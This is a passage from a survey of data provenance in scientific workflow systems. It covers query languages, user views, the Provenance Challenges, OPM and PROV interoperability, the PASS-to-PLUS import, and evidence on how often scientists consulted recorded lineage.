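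Holland and colleagues had called provenance "fundamentally not relational". Gadelha and colleagues agreed that graph databases handle recursive walks well, but pointed out that many interesting questions involve counts and averages over items scattered across the graph, which relational databases calculate efficiently. Each group's choice suited the questions it had in mind, because finding files with similar histories mainly involves comparing paths, whereas finding the average running time for each protein mainly involves grouping records.

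Because SPQL hid the joins, its users could not write some kinds of join explicitly. Other groups designed their own query languages, including vtPQL for VisTrails and QLP for nested collections of data. A scientist who learned one of these languages could not necessarily use it on another system's records.

### User views and indexes

A better query language makes questions easier to ask but does not necessarily shorten the answers. The ZOOM team addressed this by letting users choose how much of the workflow to see. In *Addressing the Provenance Challenge using ZOOM*, Cohen-Boulakia, Biton and colleagues describe "user views" built from composite steps, each of which groups several workflow steps into one. A query on a view returns the composite step and hides what happened inside it.

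In the brain-imaging workflow, for instance, a user could combine align_warp, reslice and softmean into one step called "average". This grouping also appears in Miles's list of harder questions. The answer to query 1 then changes as follows:

| | Full graph | View with "average" |
|---|---|---|
| Executions | 11 | 3 |
| Files | 26 | 14 |
| Total | 37 | 17 |

The view hides the warp parameters and the resliced images, which would probably not interest someone who only wants to know whose scans went into the atlas. Someone investigating a badly aligned scan would need the full graph.

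A view can also make the lineage less accurate if it groups the wrong steps. If the user combines all the align_warp and reslice executions into one step called "prepare", each resliced image appears to depend on all four anatomy images, although the full graph links it to only one. The same loss of precision occurs when a Taverna step takes a whole list at once, but with a view, the system still has the detailed record and can show it on request.

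An index lets a database find matching records without examining every one. PASS stored links from each file to the items it came from, so tracing a file's origins was straightforward. The developers had designed an index for tracing links in the other direction but never built it, so finding everything that a bad scan had affected meant searching the entire database. PASS also had no index of each object's versions. Its query tool often had to trace all the versions one by one, because the relevant information could be attached to any of them.

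These faults could be fixed, and Holland and colleagues concluded from them that there is no point in optimising a database for speed before knowing what people will ask. The people who set the Challenge based its nine example questions on their own experience of provenance systems, so the examples are not evidence of how often working scientists asked such questions.

### Querying large and running workflows

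Many databases now support recursive queries as standard, but the information needed to answer one is often spread over several systems. A current workflow may run on a cluster of computers, where one program decides which task to start, another assigns it to a machine, and others store measurements and error messages. *HyProv* (Bountris, Thamsen and Leser, 2025) describes how hard it is to combine these records, especially while the workflow is still running. Copying everything into one database takes up space, and the copy can go out of date. If the records stay where they are, each query has to find the right pieces and put them together.

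HyProv keeps a small central graph of the tasks and their dependencies, stores where and when each task ran, and leaves the larger records in their original databases. A scientist who knows only the name of a step, such as align_warp, can ask how much memory all its executions used. HyProv would look up the executions in its graph, find the container in which each one ran, and request the memory measurements for those containers from the monitoring system.

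Bountris and colleagues tested HyProv on artificial workflows of up to 1,000 tasks. They ran three queries three times at each size and reported these average response times:

| Question | 10 tasks | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks failed, and on which machines? | 5.8 ms | 14.5 ms | 124.3 ms |
| How much processor time did all executions of one step use? | 11.7 ms | 19.9 ms | 115.8 ms |
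| Which tasks that directly depend on a given task logged a warning? | 65.3 ms | 68.0 ms | 125.3 ms |

An eighth of a second is too short a wait to discourage users. The central graph also kept up with events. In the largest workflow, half the updates appeared in the graph within about 23 milliseconds, and the slowest took 174. Short delays matter while a workflow is running, because an empty list of failures may mean either that no task has failed or that a failure has not yet been added to the graph.

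The tests don't establish how well HyProv would handle larger workflows. Bountris and colleagues note that some workflows have tens or even hundreds of thousands of tasks. The query about failures took more than eight times as long with 1,000 tasks as with 100. If the time kept growing in proportion to the number of tasks, the query would take about 12 seconds with 100,000 tasks. That might be acceptable for a single query, but not for a screen that refreshes every second. The researchers did not compare HyProv with other systems, partly because many of those systems could not express the same queries.

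None of the three queries required following a long chain of dependencies. The query about warnings went only one step forward, to tasks that directly depended on the chosen one. In the brain-imaging workflow, a search from the first align_warp execution would check the log of the reslice execution that used its output, but not the logs of softmean, slicer or convert. HyProv's graph also links tasks rather than individual files, so the graph alone is not enough to trace a picture back to a particular scan.

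The prototype used Airflow, a workflow system in which the full list of tasks is available before the run begins. In other systems, such as Nextflow, the number of times a planned step runs may depend on the data and be unknown until the run is under way. HyProv's design allows for this by adding tasks to the graph as they appear, but the researchers did not test this. In such a workflow, someone who asks halfway through a run which results a bad scan has affected can get an answer that is correct at the time but incomplete a minute later.

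## Exchanging lineage between systems: the later Challenges, OPM and PROV

Scientific results often pass through several systems. One laboratory might align the brain scans in Taverna, a colleague might average them with a script on a computer running PASS, and somebody else might draw the pictures in VisTrails. Each system would have part of the lineage of Atlas X Graphic, in its own format and with its own names. To find out whose scans went into the picture, someone would have to join the parts. Provenance researchers began testing ways to do this at the end of 2006, and their work led to two shared models, the Open Provenance Model (OPM) and PROV.

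### The second Challenge

The second Provenance Challenge kept the brain-imaging workflow but split it into three parts: align_warp and reslice, then softmean, then slicer and convert. Under the rules on the Provenance Challenge website, each team recorded all three parts in its own system and published the records by 20 February 2007. Each team then downloaded the three parts, each from a different team, and tried to answer the nine queries as if it had recorded the whole run itself. To complete the Challenge, a team had to query at least one other team's data. The organisers also tightened the wording of the ambiguous queries.

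The organisers had considered a single run in which each workflow system executed one part, but decided this would mainly test the workflow systems. They wanted to trace data across separate runs, manual work and different recorders. Thirteen teams responded and discussed their results in Monterey, California, on 26 June 2007.

Teams translated one another's models easily, according to Simon Miles's summary on the Provenance Challenge website. The organisers had expected trouble between systems that recorded how steps followed one another and systems that recorded how data items came from other data items. Teams could bridge this difference because records of steps also listed their inputs and outputs, and records of data also named the process that produced each item. Teams could interpret one another's files with little or no contact, except when a file contained bugs.

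Differences in naming caused much more trouble. If one system recorded softmean and another recorded slicer, the atlas image would appear in both records under different names. A program tracing Atlas X Graphic backward would stop at the image that slicer read, because slicer's system had no record of an execution that produced it. The program would treat the image as an original input and return an answer that looked complete but omitted softmean and everything before it.

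VisTrails' *Second provenance challenge* page shows that three systems identified Atlas X Graphic differently. In myGrid's data, it was an output whose long identifier ended in "convert1_out_AtlasXGraphic". In Southampton's data, it was an item with a web address ending in "atlas-x.gif". In VisTrails' own data, "atlas-x.gif" was an annotation on the execution of a step. VisTrails' log contained no intermediate data, so the system could list executions but not the files between them.

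The VisTrails team translated the queries instead of the data. It defined a small common model of workflows and runs, then wrote a "wrapper" for each of the three systems to translate queries on that model into queries on the system's own records. Query 1, the full history of Atlas X Graphic, took about a tenth of a second on VisTrails' data and a second on each of the others. But the team had to link the systems by hand because they shared no identifiers. It concluded that a common model would reduce the exchange problem to efficiency and "entity resolution" (working out whether two records describe the same thing).

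Joe Futrelle, at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, tried to combine the records of seven teams. *Provenance Challenge 2* describes how he reduced each record to steps, datasets and the links between them, then matched every step and dataset by hand to its counterpart in the published workflow. Each of the three parts could come from any of the seven teams, which gave 7³ = 343 combinations to query, including 210 with parts from three different teams.

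Futrelle matched every record to the published workflow, which took only seven sets of matches. Matching the teams' records directly to each other would have required 21, one for each pair of teams. This approach worked only because every team had run the same workflow. A scientist combining records from unrelated projects would have no shared workflow to match them to.

Even so, Futrelle ran out of time and completed only query 1. Translating the records took fairly short programs, from about 2,500 bytes of code for the simplest to almost 8,900 for Karma's. Finding the identifiers and checking the matches took longer. VisTrails used small whole numbers such as 3, which are unique only within one record. Another system identified files by their location, so Futrelle used checksums (hashes of the files' contents) instead. Some records, including Karma's, made sense only to people who already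 knew the Challenge workflow. Futrelle advised teams to agree on vocabulary rather than structure, because a program can convert between structures but people have to match the words.

The participants in Monterey discussed several ways to match names. A program could compare checksums, use an item's position in the workflow, or ask the user, and could report a confidence level for each match. All of these methods can fail. Comparing checksums, for example, requires both systems to have the file's contents. It also treats two identical copies as the same item and misses a match if a single character in a header has changed.

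It would be better to avoid the problem by having the program that creates a data item name it and pass the name on with the data. Some participants suspected the Challenge had exaggerated the difficulty, because in real work the file would have to be moved from one system to the next and might keep its name. That is plausible when two programs share a disk, but less so when a scientist emails a file to a colleague who renames it.

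### The Open Provenance Model

The discussions in Monterey showed substantial agreement on what a provenance record should contain. After a workshop in Salt Lake City in August 2007, a group of participants released the first version of OPM. It was a model for exchange, so each system could keep its own storage format as long as it could translate its records into OPM and back. Moreau, Clifford and colleagues, in *The Open Provenance Model Core Specification (v1.1)*, define three kinds of node:

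- An artifact is an unchangeable piece of state, such as a file at one moment. If the file changes, the new contents are a new artifact.
- A process is an action or series of actions that results in new artifacts. In a workflow, this usually means one execution of a step.
- An agent is a person, institution or other entity that enables or controls a process.

Five kinds of edge connect the nodes, and each points from an effect to its cause:

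| Edge | Connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| used | process to artifact | softmean used a resliced image |
| was generated by | artifact to process | the atlas image was generated by softmean |
| was derived from | artifact to artifact | the atlas image was derived from a resliced image |
| was triggered by | process to process | slicer was triggered by softmean |
| was controlled by | process to agent | softmean was controlled by the scientist |

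Three of these edges (used, was generated by and was controlled by) also have a role. For example, align_warp reads two images, and roles can distinguish the reference image from the scan to align. OPM left it to each scientific community to decide what the roles meant.

The definitions are deliberately weak. A "used" edge means that the process needed the artifact to finish, not that the artifact affected every output. A stronger definition would have excluded systems that record black-box steps.

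OPM also specifies which new edges a program may infer from existing ones. If P stands for a process and A for an artifact, the one-step rules are:

1. If P<sub>2</sub> used A, and A was generated by P<sub>1</sub>, then P<sub>2</sub> was triggered by P<sub>1</sub>.
2. If P<sub>2</sub> was triggered by P<sub>1</sub>, then P<sub>2</sub> used some artifact that was generated by P<sub>1</sub>.
3. If A<sub>2</sub> was derived from A<sub>1</sub>, then some process used A<sub>1</sub> and generated A<sub>2</sub>.

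Rule 2 lets a program conclude that an artifact existed but not which one, and rule 3 does the same for a process. OPM does not permit the reverse of rule 3, so when one execution turns 100 protein names into 100 descriptions, as in the Taverna example, a program may not conclude that every description was derived from every name. *The Open Provenance Model (v1.01)* (Moreau, Plale and colleagues, 2008), the earlier version that teams used in the third Challenge, allowed a weaker conclusion by including a "may have been derived from" edge for this case. Version 1.1 dropped that edge and suggested that communities could label the processes in which every output depends on every input.

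This restriction affects longer chains too. In version 1.1, a program can conclude that an artifact came from another several steps back only by following "was derived from" edges. If a system exported the brain-imaging run with only "used" and "was generated by" edges, a program could conclude that the convert step generated Atlas X Graphic, but not that the graphic was derived from any of the scans. It could still follow the edges back to the scans, but it could identify them only as possible sources.

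An OPM graph can hold several descriptions of the same run, called accounts. One account might show a single step called "average", and another might show the nine executions inside it. Within an account, only one process can have generated each artifact, and derivations cannot form a loop. Combining accounts may create loops, so a program has to track which account each edge belongs to.

The model did not solve the naming problem. Its identifiers had to be unique only within one graph and, according to the specification, were not meant to last or to work elsewhere. After the third Challenge, version 1.1 added an optional property for a permanent, global name. This gave systems a place to put a shared name, but someone still had to ensure that both systems used the same one.

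### The third Challenge

The third Challenge, which began in March 2009, tested OPM on a new workflow from Pan-STARRS, a sky survey run from Hawaii. According to the Provenance Challenge website, the survey was to scan the whole visible sky once a week, partly to find objects that might hit the Earth. The workflow checked that the expected text files of measurements existed and had the right columns, loaded them one at a time into database tables, and then checked the tables.

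*Special Section: The third provenance challenge on using the open provenance model for interoperability* (2011) counts fourteen participating teams. They ran the workflow, exported their records as OPM graphs, imported graphs from other teams and tried to answer the same questions about them. Groth's *PC 3 Workshop Details* (2009) lists their presentations in Amsterdam in June 2009, including ones on Taverna, VisTrails, Karma, PASS and Swift.

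One question asked which step executions had been "strictly necessary" for a certain value to appear in the database's Image table. The teams' published answers varied widely:

| Who answered | Whose record | Executions in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Karma | its own | 4 |
| VisTrails | its own | 8 |
| San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) | its own | 13 |
| VisTrails | SDSC's | 15 |
| NCSA | its own | 26 |

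Some of this variation was harmless, because each team had built the workflow from different steps. For example, one of VisTrails' eight executions joined two pieces of text. But the teams also disagreed about what "necessary" meant. The Provenance Challenge's *Karma3, Indiana University* page shows that Karma followed only the data. Its four executions created the database, read the list of files, read the column names and loaded the table. On the Provenance Challenge's *NCSA* page, the answer also includes the checks and the loading of an earlier table. These steps supplied no data to the Image table, but if one of the checks had failed, the workflow would have stopped before loading the Image table.

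The two answers from SDSC's record are more revealing because they answer the same question about the same graph. On the Provenance Challenge's *VisTrails, University of Utah* page, the VisTrails team marked its result "not consistent with sdsc results!" The query code on that page and on the Provenance Challenge's *SDSC* page suggests why. SDSC traced back from the description of the file to be loaded. VisTrails started from the step that loaded the file, so it also traced that step's other inputs. The two extra executions in its result were a check on the column names and a step that would have halted the run if the check had failed.

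Neither answer is clearly wrong. OPM let VisTrails read SDSC's graph but did not specify where a search for "necessary" executions should begin. For another question, the VisTrails query used a function called "derivedFrom", but the function followed "used" and "was generated by" edges, which in OPM show only possible derivations.

On the other two main questions, the VisTrails team got the same answers from SDSC's graph as SDSC had. It found the same source file for an astronomical detection and confirmed that the workflow had checked the range of values in a table. But the team first had to study SDSC's format and rewrite its queries, which now had to search a block of text for the phrase "TargetTable" followed by the table's name, instead of looking up the name in a labelled field as they did in VisTrails' own graph.

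Taverna had a different difficulty, because its query software needed the plan of a workflow as well as the record of its run, and OPM described only the run. Missier (2009), in *Provenance challenge 3 and Taverna*, reports importing graphs from UC Davis, NCSA and Southampton by reconstructing a "minimal plausible" workflow from each one, with every process turned into a step and every role into a port. Taverna could then answer the question about the Image table from UC Davis's record.

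The reconstruction was a reasonable guess, but it could not include planned steps that never ran. It also ignored "was triggered by" edges, so Taverna lost the order of two steps if a graph recorded it only with such edges. Missier expected that Taverna could export and re-import its own records without loss, but noted that this still had to be proved.

### The fourth Challenge

The fourth Challenge ended before any team could test a complete scenario. Moreau and Groth explain in *The Fourth and Last Provenance Challenge* that the earlier rounds had concentrated on scientific workflows. This time the organisers chose a crystallography experiment because they wanted a wider scenario that included desktop computers, web downloads and people's decisions. They also wanted teams to do something impossible without provenance, since there was "no point capturing provenance if we do not make use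 of it".

About 25 people attended a planning workshop in June 2010, according to the Provenance Challenge website. The teams were to draw up sample OPM graphs by the end of November, query them by the end of February 2011 and meet again in June. A draft list of interested teams includes Missier's group at Manchester, with the note "resources permitting (currently none available)".

Meanwhile, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, had set up a working group on provenance. Several of the Challenge's organisers joined it and did not have time for both. In May 2011 Moreau and Groth proposed ending the series and declaring it a success "in having set the agenda for provenance inter-operability". The test of whether exchanged provenance could be useful therefore never took place.

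### Moving PASS records into PLUS

Researchers at Harvard and MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, tried a more demanding exchange outside the Challenges. In *Towards Query Interoperability*, Braun, Seltzer and colleagues describe importing records from PASS into MITRE's PLUS so that they could use PLUS's tools for drawing and searching lineage graphs. PASS observed programs from inside the operating system, whereas PLUS mostly stored what programs reported to it.

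Both systems could import and export OPM. However, the file the researchers moved was in PASS's own XML format, from the second Challenge, so this was not a pure test of OPM. Braun and colleagues argue that OPM either permitted the same problems or had no clear rule for avoiding them. They imported three workflows:

| Workflow | Entities, counting each version | Entities, with versions merged | Edges | File size |
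|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small test program | 114 | 25 | 36 | 27 KB |
| The brain-imaging workflow | 42,252 | 5,479 | 24,657 | 5.9 MB |
| Unpacking and compiling a program called gawk | 152,541 | 21,895 | 83,282 | 50 MB |

The test program only wrote text to a file, read it back and wrote it to a second file. The brain-imaging workflow had 45 nodes in the Chicago team's graph and 42,252 in PASS's, where each entity had almost eight versions on average.

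PLUS could search its own records for all Word documents within four steps of a "string search" process. To run the same query on PASS's records, it would have to determine which entities were documents, which processes were string searches, and what counted as a step, and each of these was a problem.

The first obstacle was the order of entries in the PASS file. PASS listed entities by their internal numbers, so the entry for a process could refer to an input file whose entry came later. PLUS did not allow records to change, so it could not create an incomplete entry for the input file and complete it later. The importer had to keep a placeholder for each forward reference until it found the missing entry, which used more memory as the PASS files grew.

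If two versions of an entity were identical, PASS did not write out the second, although other entries might still refer to it. The importer could not tell a late entry from a missing one until it had read the whole file.

PASS and PLUS differed more deeply in how they handled versions. When a file changed, PASS gave it a new version number, while PLUS would have created a separate object with a new random identifier. Suppose a program reads a list, sorts it and saves it under the same name. In PASS, version 2 comes from the program, which used version 1. If an importer merges the two versions, the file becomes its own ancestor, which a provenance graph does not allow.

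Keeping the versions separate avoids this loop but requires an edge that means "is the next version of". OPM had no such edge, and PLUS's drawing tools could not interpret one. The extra edges would also lengthen some paths, so a document four steps from a string search might appear six steps away. Braun and colleagues merged the versions and accepted that this lost information.

PASS stored an entity's type only with its first version, because later versions inherited it. If an exported file contained version 3 but not the first version, PLUS might be unable to determine whether the entity was a file or a process.

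Identifying string searches was no easier. When a process ran a program, PASS recorded the program as an input file, with nothing to mark it as the program. On many computers, the search commands grep, egrep and fgrep all run the same program file, which behaves differently depending on the name the user types. OPM had no rule for whether these were one activity or three.

Command-line arguments were also hard to exchange, because their order and repetition can matter. Some programs produce more detailed output each time the user repeats "-v". If a command includes both "--ignore-case" and "--case-sensitive", the last one may take effect, so an unordered list would not show which applied. OPM's roles could label each argument, but Braun and colleagues found no agreed way to preserve order and repetition. A query for executions of align_warp with "-m 12" also depends on order, since "12" has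 to stay next to "-m".

The systems lacked what Braun and colleagues called query interoperability. A system with this ability can import another's provenance and extract enough of its meaning for queries to find the right entities, follow all the recorded relationships, identify activities and match their settings. Parsing a file is a much weaker requirement. An automatic format check could confirm that an edge had two ends, for example, but not that it connected two different nodes. The researchers worked around the problems in their own examples, but found query interoperability impossible for workflows they had not seen and did not understand well.

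They proposed four rules for exported files:

- The file must define every entity it refers to, or say where to find out about it.
- Causes must come before their effects.
- The graph must not contain loops.
- Every entity must state its type.

They also proposed a dictionary to match names across systems. It could record, for example, that object 123456789 in PLUS was version 7 of object 42 on a certain computer running PASS. The exporting system would do most of this work, including the sorting. The paper does not report a second import to test whether these rules were enough.

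### How far the Challenges succeeded

The organisers had good reason to be pleased, because the participants had agreed on a common model within about two years of the first workshop. Braun and colleagues, despite their difficulties, also called the Challenges successful because dozens of groups with different aims had produced a largely accepted model so quickly.

The organisers' call for participation in the *Third Provenance Challenge* went further and described the second round as "demonstrating the ability to interoperate between several systems". The round showed this only under favourable conditions, in which all the teams knew the workflow and the questions in advance and could contact whoever had produced a confusing file. Even then, the VisTrails team linked records by hand, Futrelle did not finish, and VisTrails and SDSC got different answers from the same graph.

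The import into PLUS may overstate the difficulty for ordinary workflow systems, because PASS recorded far more detail than they did. But names and the meaning of a question also differed between workflow systems, whose graphs were much smaller. The evidence supports the claim that researchers agreed on how to represent provenance, but it does not show that a scientist could get reliable answers from another laboratory's unfamiliar record.

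Poor exchange of lineage between systems could have discouraged people from tracing results across them, but it cannot explain why a scientist who worked entirely in Taverna or Kepler would ignore the lineage recorded there.

### PROV and later formats

W3C published PROV in 2013. *The lifecycle of provenance metadata and its associated challenges and opportunities* (Missier, 2016) traces it back to the first Challenge. From 2009, a W3C group led by Yolanda Gil studied the need for a standard, and it reported in December 2010. The working group that followed, chaired by Moreau and Groth, wrote PROV.

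PROV kept OPM's basic structure and the term "agents", but renamed artifacts "entities" and processes "activities". Missier gives the example of Alice, who edits the first draft of a paper using two other papers as references and then delegates the proofreading to Bob. PROV can express which draft came from which, who did each job, and on whose behalf.

The four main parts of the standard define the data model, constraints and inference rules, a version for linked data on the web, and a human-readable notation. W3C also published less formal notes, including an XML format and a method for finding the provenance of something on the web.

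PROV addressed some of the problems with PASS and PLUS. It has a relation for revisions, so a system can state that one entity is a new version of another. Its constraints let a program check whether a record makes sense as a history, as well as whether its format is correct. But PROV does not specify whether grep and egrep are the same activity, or how to record the order of a program's settings. Its identifiers can be unique across the web, but two systems still have to choose the same identifier for the same file.

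W3C wanted PROV to suit many fields, so it left specialised needs, such as describing the structure of workflows, to extensions. The ProvONE extension added this structure, so that a record could combine a workflow's plan with what happened in a run. DataONE, a large American network of environmental data repositories, adopted ProvONE. Researchers have since extended PROV to AI agents.

In 2016 Missier wrote that assembling a complete history from incomplete and possibly inconsistent records in separate systems was still an open and under-studied problem. Missier also knew of no official benchmark for provenance storage and query systems, although the organisers of the second Challenge had planned in 2007 to build a collection of benchmarks.

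Workflow Run RO-Crate, a more recent format published in 2024, packages the record of a run with the files and code it describes. It has three levels of detail. The simplest covers the use of individual programs, the next covers a workflow as a whole, and the most detailed covers each step. The creator of a package states which level it follows, so a recipient can tell in advance whether it should contain the lineage of intermediate files.

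Packaging also keeps the data and its history together, which helps when a scientist sends a result to someone else. But a file's name inside a package may have no meaning outside it. If two laboratories package the same brain scan under different names, a program needs a shared identifier or a checksum to match the two copies.

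## How much recorded lineage was used, and what it failed to answer

Scientists who did all their work in one system could ignore the problems of exchanging lineage between systems, but it is unclear how often they read the lineage their own system recorded. The best evidence would be a log of lineage queries showing who made them, how often, and what they did with the answers. Most of what is known rests on weaker evidence: statements by the systems' builders, download counts, surveys of related habits, and tests of whether old workflows still ran.

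The fullest account is the 2014 Manchester report that Alper wrote for Taverna's developers. Carole Goble, one of its two reviewers, had coordinated myGrid. People this close to the project knew the software well and had little reason to understate its success. But the report contains no counts of users or queries, so its statements about use are expert judgements.

### Use at each stage of a study

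Alper divided a workflow-based study into four stages and judged how far provenance had found a use in each:

| Stage | Example of a question | Use of provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Design | In which version did someone add this step? | Intensive |
| Execution | Which service made this run fail? | Intensive |
| Analysing results | Which results concern the galaxy M31? | Sporadic |
| Publishing | Which data sources should accompany this dataset as citations? | Almost none |

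Alper's examples for the design stage came from VisTrails and Kepler. The high rating for that stage does not apply to Taverna, which did not record edits to workflows. While a workflow ran, Taverna users could follow its progress and look at intermediate values in a results panel. To find out which inputs had led to a wrong output, they usually had to open the run and inspect it by hand.

By the publishing stage, scientists needed different information. Data repositories in fields such as astronomy and biodiversity sought details of a dataset's origin, whether it was original or derived, and which galaxies or species it covered. Scientists or curators entered these details by hand, often with tools made for their field. Some also attached the trace of a run to a published article. According to Alper, they treated the trace like a core dump, the copy of a program's memory saved after a crash,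 and included it in case somebody needed to check the exact steps.

Near the end of the report, Alper wrote that provenance had until recently been a "write once read never" artefact. This is hard to reconcile with intensive use during execution. One possible explanation is that the ratings cover workflow systems in general, including software that reads its own records to resume a failed run, while the phrase appears in advice about Taverna. The phrase may also refer mainly to saved traces, which scientists could ignore even if they had watched the results panel during the run.

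The ratings also partly measure what the systems could do. Alper's diagram of the four stages shows the level of "support" for provenance, and much of the discussion concerns which systems could answer which questions. A system may support a question its users never ask. It is safer to infer disuse at the publishing stage, where Alper described scientists entering the information by hand instead.

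Alper added that scientists considered the workflow description the most important part of a result's provenance. If so, the description may have been enough for many of them. They would have needed recorded lineage only for questions about particular runs, such as which ones had used a bad scan.

### Looking for M31

Alper gave five reasons why recorded lineage was rarely used. One of the report's example questions shows how each could hinder its use. An astronomer wants all the results that a workflow has produced for the galaxy M31 (Andromeda) using coordinates from Sesame, a service that looks up the positions of named objects in the sky. The workflow calculates extinction, the dimming of light by dust. Suppose the astronomer has run it on ten galaxies, including M31.

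Taverna's trace recorded only generic links between a step's inputs and its result. If the workflow also fetched coordinates from a second catalogue as a check and passed both sets to the same step, the trace would link the result to both in the same way. The astronomer could not tell from the trace whether the calculation had used Sesame's coordinates or only compared them with the others. Researchers had tried labelling the links by hand. A system called Wings produced more specific links automatically, but only after people had described the workflow's steps and data in detail.

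Some recorded links were too coarse to show which input produced which result. Suppose a black-box step takes ten galaxies, including M31, in one call and produces one result for each. A query for the results derived from M31 returns all ten, nine of them wrongly, because the trace links every result to M31. Research prototypes could record finer links inside steps written in certain database languages, because the operations in those languages can be inspected.

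The trace records values without recording what they represent, such as a galaxy's name or an extinction measurement. An astronomer can search only by port, for example for runs in which the port "galaxy_name" received "M31". This works only if the workflow's designer gave the port a descriptive name rather than one like "input1". A designer could also declare in advance that a port produces images, but that label is the same for every run, so it cannot record that one run's image shows M31 and another's shows M33.

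Most systems, including Taverna, stored data separately from lineage, so a query over the lineage alone could not find a value such as "M31". A program had to follow the references from the lineage to the data store, load the values and check each one. Alper suggested letting workflow designers mark a few ports, such as those for a search radius or start time, whose values Taverna would copy into the provenance store.

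Minor steps cluttered the trace. The name M31 might appear in the astronomer's input, the request to Sesame, the reply, and several versions of a table that the workflow had split and merged. A search for the name would return all of these, and the trace would not show which was the final result and which were temporary copies.

Some of these obstacles were more serious than others for this question. An astronomer who ran the workflow once per galaxy, with Sesame as the only source of coordinates, would avoid the first two. Clutter would make the answer longer but not hide it. Opaque data and separate storage would remain obstacles, because the record still would not link the run to the name M31 in a form a query could use. Here, a searchable label on each run would have helped more than extra detail in the graph.

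Wings and Galaxy, a web-based system for genomics, came closer to providing such labels. Both gave data specific types and could fill in the data's attributes during a run. Taverna accepted almost any service from any field, so its developers could not know in advance which attributes mattered.

Alper based the M31 question on examples from the Provenance Challenge, where every team had answered questions of this kind. Most teams had first added information from the data files to their provenance records and then written the queries by hand. An astronomer using the ordinary software would have had to do the same. There is no evidence that an astronomer had asked the M31 question. Alper said the example queries came from a research review and warned that they might not apply to every project.

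Alper also left open a simpler explanation, that the projects using Taverna had never required provenance. Better labels would help people who had tried to use lineage and given up, but not people who had never needed it. The report favoured the other explanation and went on to present Alper's own research on summarising and labelling provenance, which would address that problem.

### File names and extra outputs

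Scientists' habits suggest that they did want some of this information. Alper described two ways they "often" built record-keeping into a workflow instead of querying the trace, but did not count how often they did so.

One workaround was to put the details into file names or port names. An astronomer might save a result as "M31_sesame_extinction.txt" and later find it by looking through a folder. The name gives the galaxy, the source of the coordinates and the type of result, the three things the query needed. The name also stays with the file when someone emails it, unless the recipient renames it.

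The other was to make an intermediate result an output of the whole workflow. Normally, the astronomer would receive only the extinction value and have to look in the trace for the coordinates it was based on. Taverna would deliver the coordinates with it if the workflow diagram had an extra line. Alper's report shows an astronomy workflow that had gained several outputs this way, which made the diagram more crowded.

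Both methods require the scientist to predict what will matter. If the astronomer later suspects that a step converted the coordinates wrongly, a file name that gives only the coordinates' source will not help, but the trace might contain the values before and after conversion. People can also mistype names, whereas the engine records the input it received.

Alper proposed a bookmarking feature as a compromise. A designer would mark the important steps or ports, and Taverna would show only those in a shorter lineage or results panel. The designer would still need some foresight, but Taverna would keep the full record, so forgetting a bookmark would not lose data.

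### Steps that only prepare data

An analysis of 260 workflows from four systems and ten scientific fields supports Alper's complaint about clutter. Alper and colleagues examined the workflows' steps by hand and sorted them into recurring types of activity, which they called motifs. An earlier stage of this work, *Common motifs in scientific workflows* (Garijo Verdejo, Corcho and colleagues, 2012), covered workflows from Taverna and Wings.

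Some motifs describe steps that a scientist would probably mention in an article, such as retrieving, analysing or visualising data. Data preparation covers shims, the small adapters between services. Data organisation includes filtering, joining and grouping. The researchers could classify more than 90% of the steps this way.

One workflow in Alper's report searches a catalogue for active regions on the Sun's surface, then searches another for flares near each region and adds a flare count to the results. Two of its steps fetch the scientific data, while others build the queries, read the responses, remove empty results and merge tables. Someone tracing a flare count back to its source has to go through these steps, each with its own inputs and outputs.

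Alper reported that, on average, up to 70% of the steps in a workflow prepared or organised data, leaving 30% that were scientifically significant. "Up to" is unclear when applied to an average, but it may mean that 70% was the highest average among several groups of workflows. The figure counts steps in workflow designs, so the proportion in recorded traces could differ if some steps ran many times.

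Whether the remaining 30% is significant also depends on the question. In the solar workflow, the step "FilterEmptyResults" is classed as data organisation. A scientist who wants only the number of flares near a region can probably ignore it, but someone counting the regions without flares would need to know what it removed. Format conversions can also matter, because they can introduce errors. A good summary would therefore hide such steps without deleting them, as ZOOM's user views did.

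The 70% figure is still evidence that complete recording produced a lot of material scientists would not report. In a 20-step workflow, it would mean 14 steps of preparation and organisation and only 6 that a scientist would describe to a colleague.

### Other testimony, surveys and download counts

In his keynote at the 2012 International Provenance and Annotation Workshop, Phil Bourne told provenance researchers that scientists were not using provenance technologies in their work. He blamed tools that were too hard to use and a lack of credit. One of the workshop's programme chairs recorded this in a blog post, Think Links' *Thoughts from IPAW 2012* (2012), and agreed that the field had to do better at getting its methods to scientists.

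This testimony is useful because neither the speaker nor the audience had an obvious interest in exaggerating the failure. But Bourne was complaining about the use of provenance tools in general. A scientist who never installs a recorder has no lineage to consult, so low adoption does not show how often the tools' users looked at the records.

*Provenance Management in Practice* (Ooms, 2009) also reports successful use of provenance during execution. Ooms tested the research system e-BioFlow on a large bioinformatics workflow. The system searched its provenance for earlier executions of three steps and reused their stored outputs, which improved the workflow's performance by 19%. While getting the workflow to run, Ooms also used a graphical browser to find error messages and their causes, and a query to collect all the pie charts from a run.

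These results fit Alper's view that provenance was most useful around execution. However, Ooms had designed the caching method and the browser, so the debugging example does not show that an ordinary biologist could have used them as easily. In the caching example, only the software queried the lineage, and a scientist might have noticed only that the workflow finished sooner. Evidence that people rarely opened provenance records therefore does not prove that the records had no use.

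*Data Provenance for Sport* (Simmons, Vajda and colleagues, 2018), a test by outsiders, found that VisTrails and PROV, without extensions, were a poorer fit for the work of sports analysts. In its scenario, based on real problems, a footballer disputes a performance score and asks to see the video clips behind it. The analyst has saved the intermediate spreadsheet, but it contains anonymous player codes and times instead of names and clips, so the analyst has to reverse the coding and find each clip by hand.

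This is effectively a lineage query, and neither VisTrails nor PROV could fully describe the work behind it. VisTrails had trouble with manual tasks, such as marking events in a video. PROV could represent a manual task but lacked the detail needed to repeat an automatic one. Simmons and colleagues also thought that analysts would find terms such as "entity" and "activity" unfamiliar. They were proposing their own notation, and the analyst in their scenario was imaginary, so this is evidence of how well the systems suited such work more than of how much people used them.

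Download counts can overstate how many people used a workflow system, because one person may download several versions and another may install the program and never open it. In February 2012, Soiland-Reyes's *myExperiment 2.0* put Taverna's downloads at about 85,000. myExperiment, a website where scientists shared workflows, had about 5,000 registered users and 2,200 workflows from around 21 systems. *Enabling Reproducible Science with VisTrails* (Koop, Freire and Silva, 2013) reported over 40,000 downloads of VisTrails.

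Even regular users of these programs may not have wanted lineage. Koop and colleagues wrote that some people chose VisTrails to compare pictures, while others were most interested in capturing provenance. They did not report the size of each group or how often the second group consulted the provenance it captured.

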